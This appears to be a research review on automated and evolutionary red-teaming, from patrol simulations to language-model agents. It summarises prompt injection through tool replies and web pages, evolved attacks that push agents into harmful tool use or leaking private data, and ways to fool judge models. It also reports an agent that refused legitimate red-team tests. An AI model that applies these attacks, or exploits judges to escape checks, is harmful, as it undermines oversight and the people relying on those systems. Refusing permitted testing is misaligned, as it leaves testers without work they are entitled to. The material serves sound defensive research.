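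*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an intruder gains by watching a robot patrol before attacking. The intruder chooses one place to attack and succeeds if no robot visits it for a set time, between 30 seconds and three minutes. The intruder knows where the robots are and how long ago they visited each place.

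This intruder trains a small neural network to predict where an attack would succeed, rather than learning from rewards. It can collect training examples without attacking. If an attack takes 90 seconds, the intruder notes the situation, waits 90 seconds and checks whether a robot has come by. It starts from scratch in every test, watches for at least half of the available time, and then attacks when the network predicts success.

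Ward and colleagues used recordings of simulated patrols with four patrol strategies, three maps and teams of one to 12 robots. They used 50 recordings for each combination. With five minutes available, the learning intruder succeeded in 60% of tests, compared with 53% for an intruder that chose its time and place at random. With an hour available, the figures were 76% and 52%. A hypothetical intruder that could foresee the patrol's movements succeeded in 97%, so the learning intruder missed many opportunities.

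Its advantage over random attacks was relatively greater against larger patrols:

| Patrol robots | Random intruder | Learning intruder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 53% | 70% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 35% | 55% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 25% | 44% | 1.8 |

A single robot leaves most places unguarded, so almost any attack succeeds, but when 12 robots are on patrol, the intruder has to time its attack.

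Ward and colleagues also tried an intruder that simply attacked a place as soon as a robot had left it. Against one patrol strategy, this worked 57% of the time, compared with 42% for random attacks and 64% for the learning intruder. Against two other strategies it worked only 25% of the time, less than half as often as random attacks, because robots using those strategies often turned round and came straight back. As with the greedy attacks on wireless networks, how well a simple rule works can depend heavily on whether it fits the tested system.

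A smaller test used 25 recordings of three real robots in an office. With 20 minutes available, the learning intruder succeeded in 68% to 92% of tests, depending on how long the attack took, and random attacks succeeded in 56% to 80%. The difference was 12 percentage points at each attack length, which is only three recordings.

These results show that watching before attacking helps, but Ward and colleagues did not compare their intruder with an evolved plan. A fixed plan would probably be unreliable here, because the robots' starting positions varied. Because the test used recordings, the robots also could not respond to the intruder. This ruled out decoys, one of the main strengths of an evolved group attack.

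A fair comparison would use the same number of runs for an evolutionary search and a reinforcement-learning attacker against the same team, then test both results from new starting positions. The evolved plan might take less computation to find and would be easier to replay and study. The learned attacker would probably work better from the new positions, but it might need many more runs to train.

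### When random testing is good enough

Random testing is hard to beat when failures are common. In Cart-Pole, it could find hundreds of failures within a thousand runs. A developer then needs more help sorting and repairing failures than finding them. Random testing also works well when the search can change only one or two numbers, as in Mountain Car.

A guided search also loses its advantage on a plateau, where all candidates have the same score. It may do worse than random testing there, because mutated candidates resemble their parents and so explore less of the search space than new random ones. The STARLA study explicitly assumed that rewards were neither pass-or-fail nor noisy, since rewards of either kind could not guide the search.

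When scores are noisy, a guided search needs more runs per candidate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs, 2% of random candidates cause a failure, and each candidate needs ten runs for a reliable score. Random testing can run each candidate once and spend ten more runs on each one that fails, so it can test about 833 candidates and confirm about 17 failures. A guided search that runs every candidate ten times can try only 100, so at least 17% of them must fail to match that. A search can easily reach that rate if the score is informative, but not if most of the differences between scores are due to chance.

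A tester often does not know in advance which of these conditions apply. Random runs are an easy way to find out, and a genetic algorithm needs them anyway for its first generation. If the first few hundred produce many varied failures, the tester can start repairing them. If they produce none, but some runs come much closer to failure than others and do so again when repeated, a guided search can use those differences to choose new tests.

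## How is the method applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. The agent reads a request, then repeatedly picks a tool, such as a search engine or an email account, and reads the tool's output until it has finished the task. Testers can still run candidate attacks in a simulator and score the results, but the attacks are now text instead of lists of moves.

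*AgentDrift* (2026) describes a run as a user's request followed by a series of steps. Each step consists of the agent's written reasoning, the tool it picks, the values it passes to the tool, and the tool's reply. The agent's next action depends on that reply, whose content may have been written by someone other than the user. An attacker who controls one reply can therefore influence the agent without changing the user's request or the agent's software.

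### What an attack consists of

The search can control several kinds of text:

- **A message.** In *T-MAP*, the attack is the request that starts the run.
- **A document.** *SafeSearch* (2025) adds one unreliable web page to the results of an agent's first search and leaves the genuine results in place.
- **A tool's reply.** This could be a database record or a line in a log.
- **Instructions for a simulated user or another agent.** A second language model follows these instructions and talks to the tested agent.

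Messages, documents and tool replies are fixed texts, so they resemble the open-loop lists in the football test. Instructions for a simulated user produce a closed-loop attack, because the model following them reads each of the agent's answers before writing the next message.

An attack's timing is the turn at which its text appears. *ToolHazard* (2026) placed attacks at the earliest possible point in a run, the second earliest or a random one, and found that earlier attacks succeeded more often. But in *VPI-Bench* (2025), the agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to text that appeared late, while the one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to text that appeared early. *ChronosAttack* (2026) attacks only through timing and leaves the content of every tool reply unchanged.

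The effect of an attack can also come late. *CoDeL* (2026) measures this latency as the number of turns between when the attack text becomes readable and when the agent abandons its task. If the text becomes readable in turn 3 and the agent abandons its task in turn 7, the latency is four turns. The program can determine exactly when the text becomes readable, but a language model has to estimate from the record when the agent abandons its task.

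The evolutionary studies below either put the attack at the start of the run or leave its timing to a simulated user or agent. A search could instead treat the turn when the attack occurs as one more entry in the candidate attack.

### One round of the search

Suppose an airline's agent can look up bookings and change them, and a tester wants to know what kinds of customer lead it to make mistakes. One round of an evolutionary search could go as follows:

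1. The population consists of ten written descriptions of customers. One customer gives a single detail per message. Another changes the travel date after the agent has quoted a price.
2. A language model plays each customer against the agent in a mock booking system.
3. The program compares the final booking with what the customer asked for and counts the wrong entries. A high score means a better attack.
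4. The search keeps the descriptions with the highest scores.
5. A language model reads two of them, together with the records of their runs, and writes a new one. This customer gives a single detail per message and changes the date halfway through.

Each part has a counterpart in the earlier tests:

| Part | Attack as a list of actions | Attack as text |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Random change to an action | A language model rewrites the text |
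| Crossover | Start of one list joined to the end of another | A language model combines ideas from two texts |
| Finding where a run went wrong | Jump in the nearness measure | A language model reads the record |
| Score | Nearness measure, or number of steps to the failure | Final state, tool calls or a grade from a language model |

Joining halves of two descriptions or replacing random words would often produce nonsense. A language model can change the meaning of a text and keep it readable, much as the remainder trick kept every list of football moves executable. It can also act as a targeted operator. If the agent entered the wrong date and then corrected it, the count of wrong entries is zero, as it would be for a harmless conversation, but the model can find the near miss in the record and use it to revise the description.

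An early example is *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which filled a MAP-Elites grid with attack prompts for language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that a prompt that works for one kind of harm may work for another after a small change, so each round takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit the features of another. The grid matters here too because a search with a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

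### Keeping the numbers

A tester can also keep ordinary crossover and mutation and use a language model only to write the final text. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* does this for in-car assistants. A candidate is a row of features, such as the type of venue the driver wants, its minimum rating, how polite the driver is, and whether a word is missing. The program stores each feature as a number. For example, if the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. A language model then turns the row into a spoken request.

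Crossover can create ratings near those of the parents because ratings have an order, but it only swaps venue types, which have no order. Swapping avoids the false order that made action types awkward to handle with a particle swarm. The program also removes nonsensical combinations, such as a type of food for a hospital.

Each search had a two-hour limit and a population of 20, and was repeated six times. On an open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5, guided search found an average of 209 failures, compared with 56 for random testing. On BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, guided search did significantly better than random testing with only one of three language models.

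Plain guided search again found more failures than random testing, but they were less varied. The study drew equally large samples of failures from each method and grouped similar ones. Plain guided search covered 72% of the groups on average, and random testing covered 78%. A version of the search that rewarded distance from earlier failures also covered 78%, and it still found more failures than random testing in most settings.

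### Learning from the record of tool calls

*T-MAP* tests whether an agent carries out a harmful request with its tools, not just whether it writes something harmful. Its main experiment used agents built on GPT-5-mini in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The archive had 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack.

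In each round, the program picks a parent from a cell with a successful attack, and a target cell at random. One language model lists what helped the parent succeed and what made the target's present attack fail. Another writes a new attack for the target cell. It also consults a table of tool pairs, which records how often the agent managed to use one tool straight after another and why it failed when it did not. A judge, also a language model, then places the run on one of four levels:

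- level 0: the agent refuses
- level 1: the agent calls tools, but they return errors
- level 2: the agent completes part of the harmful task
- level 3: the agent completes all of it.

These levels roughly measure how close an attack came to the intended harm. If the new attack reaches the same level as the old one, the judge compares the two records and keeps the attack that came closer.

The iterative methods could try 300 attacks per environment. The table gives the share of the 64 cells whose best attack reached level 3, and the share whose best attack ended in a refusal, averaged over the five environments:

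| Method | Level 3 | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| One attack per cell, no search | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Repeated independent attempts | 10.0% | 63.1% |
| Refining each cell's own attack | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Evolution without analysis of the record | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| *T-MAP* | 57.8% | 12.5% |

The 57.8% is a share of the best attacks, not of all 300. The most useful comparison is with repeated independent attempts, because it shows what the same language model achieves without selection. The limit of 300 attacks excludes the extra language-model calls that *T-MAP* makes for every candidate.

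Unlike the delivery test, this study measured the value of its targeted changes. In a separate comparison, the full method reached level 3 in 58.4% of cells. That figure fell to 49.8% without the analysis of successes and failures, and to 45.7% without the table of tool pairs. The table mainly prevented errors, as removing it raised the share of runs that ended at level 1 from 11% to 20%.

### Difficult users with a solvable task

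In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) evolved simulated users instead of malicious requests. Tests of customer-service agents usually use a language model to play a cooperative user, but real users may be vague or add requirements one at a time.

A difficult user can make a task impossible, for example by giving the wrong booking number. The agent then fails for a reason unrelated to its own ability. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from an existing benchmark with varied users and found that in 28% of them the simulated user had made an error critical to the task. Bergmann's corrective step dealt with the same problem in wireless networks.

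The search evolves personas, which are general descriptions of how a user behaves. A language model reads a parent persona's conversation records and rewrites the persona to expose a weakness in the agent. The program rejects personas that are unclear, tied to one particular task or nearly identical to earlier ones. The new persona must then lower the agent's score further than its parent did and pass an integrity check, which limits how many of the agent's failures may come from the simulated user breaking the rules of the task.

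Personas that pass go into a Pareto comparison in which every task is a separate goal. This keeps a persona that causes trouble on only a few tasks if no other persona matches it on those tasks. With so many goals, the comparison alone would eliminate few personas, so the program also limits the size of the set and keeps those with the lowest average scores.

Xie and colleagues evaluated the chosen persona on tasks that the search had not used. For an agent running on GPT-5.4, the average task score fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. On help-desk tasks for a telephone company, it fell from 81.5% to 56.2%. They then repeated the search for seven agents in four domains. The score fell in all 28 cases, with a median drop of 22.9 points, although one agent's score fell by only 0.8 points on mathematics problems.

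Xie and colleagues compared their method with four fixed types of difficult user and an adapted version of an earlier evolutionary method, which had the same goal and search budget. They tested two agents in four domains. Their method caused the largest drop in all eight cases, with a median lead of 7.5 points over the best alternative.

Removing the integrity check weakened the attacks. On the help desk, the drop for GPT-5.4 shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that without the check, the search finds shortcuts that break particular tasks and do not carry over to new ones. The scoring may also contribute, since the final evaluation leaves out invalid runs and so gives a search no credit for them.

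The effect of the personas also depended on which language model played the user. When a different model played the help-desk persona against the same agent, the drop was only 4.3 or 4.9 points instead of 25.3. A written persona is therefore less exact than a list of button presses, and a tester who wants to reproduce a failure needs to record both the persona's text and the model that played the user.

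### Agents that try to obtain private information

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, put three agents in a simulated world with mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. The tested agent holds someone's private information, and the attack agent tries to obtain it. The third agent, a bystander, represents the person the information is about, who has shared it with the tested agent. The tested agent fails if one of its actions, such as sending an email, includes a private item.

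The search changes the attack agent's instructions. Its score depends on how soon each item leaks:

score = average over all items of 1 − log(l) ÷ log(l + 1),

where l is the number of the tested agent's action that leaks the item. Higher is better for the attacker, and an item that never leaks adds nothing. A leak in the first action scores 1, a leak in the second 0.37, and a leak in the tenth 0.04. Like the football formula, this rewards quick success. Unlike the football formula, it gives every run without a leak the same score of zero, however close the tested agent came to a leak. Zhang and Yang acknowledge that many attacks produce no signal at all. The search relies on a language model to read the records and work out what to try next.

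To cope with this plateau, the search runs 30 threads in parallel, each with its own instructions. In each of ten steps, it simulates every thread's instructions once, then runs ten more simulations using the best ones, for a total of 40 simulations per step and 400 per scenario. When a step sets a new record, the search shares the best runs with all threads. Sharing at every step worked less well because the threads became too similar.

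Zhang and Yang alternated between searching for attacks and searching for instructions that would protect the tested agent. All three agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. They searched on five scenarios and then had a language model adapt the attacks to 100 new ones. The table shows the average scores:

| Stage | Five search scenarios | 100 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 3.4% | 31.2% |
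| After the first attack search | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| After the first defence search | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| After the second attack search | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| After the second defence search | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The rise from 3.4% to 76.0% is so large partly because Zhang and Yang had chosen five scenarios with very little leakage at the start. The rise from 31.2% to 49.4% on new scenarios better indicates how much the attacks increase leakage in general. The first defence had seemed almost complete, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the serious weakness that the second attack search found. Zhang and Yang then searched for a third set of attacks but had difficulty finding any that increased leakage further.

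The attacks were partly specific to the model they had evolved against. The first set scored 76.0% against GPT-4.1-mini but 69.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, even though nano is a weaker model and had leaked more under basic instructions.

### Judges and recorded states

A program can score a run by checking what the agent did, or a language model can read the record of the run and grade it. Both need more than the agent's final answer because, as *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) points out, an answer that looks helpful may accompany an unsafe tool call.

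Checking the final state works well when the tester can define the failure exactly. The test of BMW's car-control prototype compared the state of the car with the state the driver had asked for, and checked that nothing else had changed. If the driver asks the agent to open the front left window and it also switches off the headlights, the test detects the mistake even if the agent's reply is perfect.

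But a check of the final state misses an agent that tries to delete a protected file and fails because it lacks permission. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) therefore uses both a script for each task, which checks for specific damage, and GPT-4.1, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions to find unsafe attempts. The study also counts the runs that GPT-4.1 rated safe even though the script found damage, which shows some of what GPT-4.1 misses.

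Building a working database for every test takes a lot of effort, so *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) has a language model infer what the database would contain after each tool call. Human reviewers checked 50 of these updates and found 92% correct. Errors can still accumulate over a long run. If each update had an independent 8% chance of being wrong and nothing corrected it later, 43% of runs with ten tool calls would end with a correct inferred database.

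### How a search exploits a judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent behaves harmlessly in 1,000 runs, and the judge wrongly reports a failure in 2% of them, giving the tester 20 false failures. In a random test, this is a limited problem because the reported failure rate is 2% and someone can read the 20 records.

A search treats those 20 runs as its best attacks. Suppose it makes 50 variants of each, for another 1,000 runs, all harmless. A judge often makes a mistake because of something in the text, which the variants inherit. If half of them mislead the judge in the same way, the second generation contains 500 false failures, compared with about 20 if the judge's mistakes were random. The reported failure rate rises from 2% to 50%.

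Zhang and Yang's ten extra runs protect against a lucky result more than against a flaw in their leak detector, because repeating a run does not remove mistakes that the detector makes every time. The detector had an easy task, since it only had to recognise private items in an action, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen actions. The search does not choose actions at random, though, so the error rate among its best attacks could be higher.

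Even a modest false-alarm rate does great damage when real failures are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the share of reported failures that are real:

share = πη ÷ (πη + (1 − π)φ),

where π is the share of runs that really fail, η is the chance that the judge detects a real failure, and φ is the chance of a false alarm. If 0.5% of runs fail, the judge detects 90% of them and the false-alarm rate is 2%, only 18% of the reported failures are real. *Agentic Security* estimates the false-alarm rate of simple pattern-matching scorers at about 30%. At that rate, the share falls to 1.5%. The paper describes a test that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase in the request.

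Language models make systematic mistakes too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o graded up to 35% of punctuation-only answers as correct. The study tested grading rather than safety, but a search could find this kind of weakness by accident.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how well automatic judges detect harmful text under attack. On 6,642 chat-model answers labelled by people, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the set left out the easy refusals that judges usually get right. The result is still relevant to search-based testing, because a search also keeps only what its judge has flagged. One attack method generates many answers and keeps any that the judge flags as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for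 false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem. The same study found requests on which almost all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people. In *T-MAP*, the judge's grades correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those of three other language models, but at only 0.83 with those of human annotators.

A better safeguard is to score tool calls and final states wherever possible, and to have people read a sample of the failures the search reports. Xie and colleagues had people review 150 failures that had passed automatic checks. The task was still valid in 148 of them, and reviewers identified a mistake by the agent in 143. False failures are therefore avoidable, at least when the benchmark defines success and the search has to keep the task solvable.

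### Particle swarms

No published study appears to use a particle swarm to attack tool-using language-model agents. Some related work uses the word "swarm" in a different sense. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the swarm is a group of language-model agents that search for attacks in teams and share notes, without the positions and velocities of a particle swarm.

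*SwarmAgentic* (2025) adapts particle swarm optimisation to text, but uses it to design agent systems rather than test them. Each particle is a written description of a system. A language model revises it by fixing its flaws and borrowing from the particle's own best version and the best version in the swarm. Older work uses particle swarms to attack programs that process text. In *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024), a particle is a sentence with some words replaced, and the velocity gives the probability that each word will change.

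A tester could adapt either method to agents, or run an ordinary swarm on the car study's features whose values have an order, such as minimum rating or requested temperature.

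## How does automated search compare with human red-teamers?

Automated methods beat people in the few direct comparisons available. Those comparisons do not show how much of the lead came from the search itself, because the two sides may also have differed in skill, time and number of attempts. The early papers on games and rescue teams did not compare search with human testers.

### A search that imitates a tester

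Chan and colleagues saw their genetic algorithm as simulating the intuition that people use to find "sweet spots" in computer games, sequences of moves that work far too well. Hudson and colleagues drew a similar parallel with exploratory testing. A human tester reads the record of each run for hints of a failure, then uses knowledge of the system to devise an attack that should produce stronger hints. A genetic algorithm uses a fitness score to detect the hints, and crossover and mutation to create the next attack.

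Automated search differs most from human red-teaming in how it uses the record of a run. The search reduces the whole run to one score, while a person can often see why the run went badly. Someone who watched the delivery vehicles turn for home and then set out again might guess the cause after a single run and time the next order to exploit it.

None of the tests on FIFA-99, the rescue team or StarCraft gave human testers the same task and budget as the search, so they allow only an indirect comparison, based on the faults that remained after earlier human testing. The search found repeatable goals in FIFA-99, which was already an old game when the Calgary group tested it, and crashes in StarCraft programs that had entered a public competition. But the developers may never have looked for these faults, or may have known about them and given priority to other work.

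The rescue test would have suited a comparison with human red-teamers well. The search managed only about 90 runs in five hours, and a person could have watched nearly as many, so a machine's usual advantage in number of attempts would hardly have mattered.

### Military planners and evolved plans

Researchers at DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation in Singapore, developed a method called automated red teaming, in which an evolutionary algorithm designs the attacking side's plans in a military simulation. In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) credit the name to a 2007 paper by Choo and others at DSO, and the idea to Ilachinski in 2004. In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) trace it to Upton and McDonald in 2003. By 2011 the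 Singapore software could also use a particle swarm.

*Automated Red Teaming* (Chua, Sim and colleagues, 2008) compared automated with manual red-teaming on two maritime security scenarios. It reported that the automated results were better "in general" and that some of the solutions were surprising. The study is more relevant than most later ones because it compares the two approaches directly and its automated search was evolutionary. But it covers only two scenarios, and "in general" suggests that people sometimes did as well or better.

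The scenarios came from two international workshops where military analysts and programmers worked together on simulations. One scenario was probably the defence of key coastal installations, which Chung, Seng and colleagues (2007) had studied with automated red teaming at the first workshop, in *Team 7*. Two members of that team also helped write the 2008 comparison, so the evaluation was not independent of the people who used and promoted the tool.

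Ranjeet and colleagues later ran their own genetic algorithm on the coastal scenario. Two to five unarmed intruder boats try to reach land, while three patrol boats follow fixed routes and chase any intruder that comes within sensor range. Each candidate attack is a set of numbers that determines the intruders' speed and how strongly patrol boats and other intruders attract or repel them, so the intruders react to the boats they meet.

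The algorithm tried 20 candidates in each of 50 generations and simulated each candidate 20 times, or 20,000 simulations per search. Evaluating a candidate took less than a second on an ordinary computer, so a search took less than 17 minutes. With three attackers, the algorithm found a decoy plan in which one boat distracts the patrol while the other two slip past.

At one minute per simulation, a person would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to get through 20,000 simulations. Human planners will normally try far fewer plans, and that difference alone can let the search find the best one. Suppose a search tries 1,000 plans, a human team tries ten, and the two sets are equally good on average. The search then finds the best plan 99% of the time, even if it learns nothing from one plan to the next. Good human planners should find the best plan more than 1% of the time, but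 showing what evolution adds would require a control group of 1,000 random plans.

Using the simulator to score both sides also favours the search, which optimises that score directly, while a human planner may be thinking of the real sea. An officer might suggest that an intruder pose as a fishing boat in distress. That could be an excellent plan, but it would score nothing in a simulator with no radio and no rule about helping boats in trouble.

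Later papers repeat the result without adding evidence. Ranjeet and colleagues write that the Singapore method "is claimed" to discover better tactics than manual red-teaming. Their own experiment tests evolved attackers against a simulated patrol, with no human planners on the attacking side.

### People and programs attacking language models

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* has much larger numbers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses records from Crucible, a collection of security challenges for AI systems. It counts pairs of one user and one challenge, and asks whether the user solved the challenge. Users who worked by hand succeeded in 47.6% of pairs. The table shows the results for those who used automation, with the number solved worked out from the percentages:

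| How the user worked | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Both groups together | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |

The automated success rate was 1.46 times the manual one, and automation did better in most types of challenge, though the size of its advantage varied a lot. But these users chose their own methods, and only 3% to 5% of them automated anything. People who can write a program to attack a language model are probably better at attacking language models in general. If experts solve 70% of challenges by either method, beginners solve 47%, and experts automate while beginners don't, the automated success rate will be 23 percentage points higher even though automation made no difference.

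Other effects could work in the opposite direction. Someone who solves an easy challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the manual group gets more of the easy wins. Users may also turn to automation only after getting stuck, which would put harder challenges in the mixed group. This could explain why the mixed group did worse than the purely automated one, so its lower rate is not good evidence against combining manual and automated work.

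Counting pairs also hides the number of attempts. Suppose a person sends 32 messages, each with a 2% chance of success, and a program sends 1,200, each with a 0.1% chance. The person has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, and the program has a 70% chance. These figures are invented, but they give almost the same success rates as the Crucible records. The program would solve more challenges even though each of the person's messages is 20 times as likely to work.

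A comparison should not necessarily correct for the number of attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which uses both human and automated attacks to evaluate defences for language models, notes that an automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans and still be more efficient in elapsed time or in the number of successful attacks. A developer whose system faces the public should care about attacks that take little effort, even if most attempts fail, while one who blocks users after ten suspicious messages should care more about the success rate per message.

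The same paper warns against using the average human as the standard. Open competitions attract both experts and beginners, and some entrants submit the same attack repeatedly, perhaps with a script. Suppose 400 beginners and ten experts make ten attempts each, and the beginners succeed 1% of the time and the experts 30%. The average success rate is 1.7%, which is a poor measure of what the experts can do.

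Comparing a single automated search with the best of 410 human entrants favours the humans, because the best entrant was selected from many people who varied in talent and luck. The proper comparison is with the best of many automated searches run with different settings. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not declare either humans or automated search the general winner, and treats both kinds of attack as necessary for judging a defence.

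Neither study of language models reports results for genetic algorithms separately. The Crucible figures compare all automated work with all manual work, so a program that only sends a prepared list of messages counts as automated even though it does no searching. The figures also measure whether a user solved a challenge, so they do not show which method would find a greater variety of weaknesses in a single system.

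Work from 2026 focuses more on saving labour. *Redefining AI Red Teaming In The Agentic Era* (2026) argues that operators spend weeks assembling attacks, ways of transforming them and programs that score the results, then have to rebuild everything if the results are poor. The paper introduces a language-model agent that does the assembly and can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transformations and 130 scorers. Pairing each attack with a single transformation already gives over 20,000 combinations, which helps explain why the work takes operators weeks.

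The "weeks to hours" in the paper's subtitle refers to this work, not to a test in which people and the agent attacked the same system and the agent found more. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* also cautions that the reported 85% success rate came from Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model released in April 2025, and is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

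An agent that automates the operator's work can refuse to set up a test, a weakness that a genetic algorithm does not have. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused legitimate tests because its underlying language model treated the operator's goal as harmful. These refusals could leave the most dangerous topics untested, and someone has to notice the gaps.

### What people still have to judge

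*Modeling and simulation of Red Teaming* (2009), a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, asks why computers should not outperform red teams as chess programs outperform people. It considers using computers both to support human teams and, in some situations, to replace them. Chess suits computers better than red teaming does, because its rules are complete and a program can practise on the actual game. A red-teaming simulator, such as one of a harbour, leaves out most of the real setting, and a person has to decide what counts as winning.

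That decision can shape the results in ways that are easy to miss. Ranjeet and colleagues scored each attack by the formula

fitness = s × n² − c + n,

where s is the share of simulations in which an attacker reached land, n is the number of attackers, and c is the average number lost. A high score is good. With two attackers, losing one more boat costs as much as a fall of 25 percentage points in the success rate. With five attackers, it costs only as much as a fall of four points.

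Ranjeet and colleagues observed that small groups went around the patrol, while larger groups confronted it more directly and lost more boats. They treat this as a change of tactics, but the formula may have caused part of it, because it penalizes each lost boat less as the group grows. Comparing groups of different sizes would require keeping the penalty for each lost boat constant.

A person also needs to check whether the attackers' speed is realistic. The search could choose any value from 0 to 100, while the patrol boats cruised at 60 and gave chase at 80. The evolved attackers got through almost every time, which Ranjeet and colleagues partly attribute to their higher speed. This is a serious weakness if smugglers on that coast really have faster boats than the patrol, but otherwise the search has only exploited an unrealistically high speed limit.

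Decraene and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in earlier work on a different scenario, in which five attackers try to damage ten anchored merchant ships guarded by seven patrol vessels. Researchers had varied the number of points on each attacker's route and found that three gave the most effective plans. The fitness scores alone would not have revealed why, but Decraene and colleagues investigated and concluded that the simulation probably ended before the attackers could reach a fourth point. Longer routes might have been better given more time.

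Software can enforce some realism once a person has specified it. Decraene and colleagues' program accepts a list of constraints, such as a rule that raising one ability must lower another. In games, realism is partly a matter of taste. The designers of FIFA-99 accepted many of the evolved goals but considered others unrealistic and wanted to change the game to prevent them.

People can also notice failures that nobody thought to define. Suppose the patrol boat in the harbour rams the ferry while chasing intruder A, then recovers and stops B far from the pier. The failure condition covers only the pier, so the run scores poorly and the search drops the plan. A person watching would stop the test immediately. Language models can now do some of this monitoring, as in *T-MAP*, but they need instructions broad enough to cover the collision with the ferry.

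*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red-teaming as thinking critically about whether a proposed solution suits the problem. On this view, it goes beyond any testing by technical people, whether manual or automated. For instance, a red team might ask whether a fence would protect the pier better than a patrol boat, a question that no attack plan can answer.

Automated search is better at repetitive work. It can try a decoy's turn at each minute of the run, replay a successful attack 100 times and keep an exact record of it. A human tester who breaks the system by steering a boat with a joystick may struggle to repeat the attack. Good recording tools reduce this difference by letting the tester save a manual attack and replay it like an evolved one, although the replay will no longer react to unexpected events.

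### Combining people and search

From the start, the Singapore group presented automated red teaming as a complement to manual work. Ranjeet and colleagues likewise expect experts to check promising attacks. Decraene and colleagues add that these checks can expose errors in the simulation, which analysts correct before searching again.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) offers some evidence on combining human and machine ideas. The paper describes a system of language-model agents that chooses attacks using a memory of earlier results and can also propose new attacks. Against the open model Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded in 75% of cases using only attacks devised by people and in 78% using only attacks it had proposed itself. For both combined, the paper reports 82% in its table and 86% in its text.

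Combining the two sets therefore added four or eight points to the better separate result. If their successes had been independent and the system had been able to try both sets in full, it would have reached 94.5%. The smaller gain suggests that both sets failed on many of the same cases, or that the system did not always pick the right attack. Humans contributed only ready-made attacks, so the experiment does not measure what a person could add by watching the runs and adjusting the attacks. The system is also not a genetic algorithm.

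In tests on delay-tolerant networks, Bucur and Iacca's greedy attacks, built on one human insight, also beat a far longer evolutionary search on one of the protocols. A tester who puts such attacks into the first generation should still include random plans, because a population of only expert ideas may keep the search close to those ideas.

A trial of combining human testers with automated search would need three groups of testers with similar skills: one working by hand, one running a search without intervening, and one free to watch the search and change its starting plans or scores. The organisers would assign people to the groups at random to prevent the self-selection in the Crucible records. They would also give everyone the same number of hours and simulations to prevent the imbalance in attempts that probably helped the Singapore search. Reviewers who did not know which group had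 found an attack would then judge whether it was realistic and count the distinct faults.

Repairing the faults can also be partly automated, although Decraene and colleagues describe it as slow manual work in most studies of automated red teaming. In competitive co-evolution, the defenders evolve too, so the program searches for a better patrol and better attacks at the same time. Hingston and Preuss, in *Red teaming with coevolution*, designed an algorithm for analysts that evolves strong plans together with the most dangerous replies to them. An analyst can then see what a new patrol route achieves and how an enemy would probably respond. However, a defence evolved against many attacks may be only average against each of them, and someone has to decide whether that is better than stopping the most likely attack every time.

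## What does a test result show about the real system?

A failure in a simulator proves that the simulated system can fail. It proves the same about the real system only if the simulator accurately models everything the failure depends on. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret because the usual statistics for tests without failures do not apply.

### When the search finds a failure

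Some tests run the real system. The football search used FIFA-99 itself, and the StarCraft attackers fought the actual competition entries in the original game, so the crashes there were real. Tests of patrol boats and delivery vehicles use a simplified model of the world, so a failure may come from the simplification even if it recurs in repeated runs and is not a judge's false alarm.

Suppose a simulator runs the decoy attack with the patrol boat sailing at 15 metres per second and intruder A at 14. The chase starts at the pier with A 600 metres ahead. The patrol boat needs ten minutes to catch A and another ten to return. B reaches the pier in 12 minutes, so the attack succeeds. If the real patrol boat sails at 16 metres per second, it catches A in five minutes and returns in another five, in time to stop B. An error of 7% in the patrol boat's speed changes the outcome, while a much larger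 error in wave height might make no difference.

The tester can repeat the attack at every speed the real boat might reach. An attack that works at all of them is more likely to work at sea. One that works only at 15 metres per second may still point to a real fault, because the rule "chase the nearest boat" is part of the patrol software, not the simulator, and a faster decoy could exploit it.

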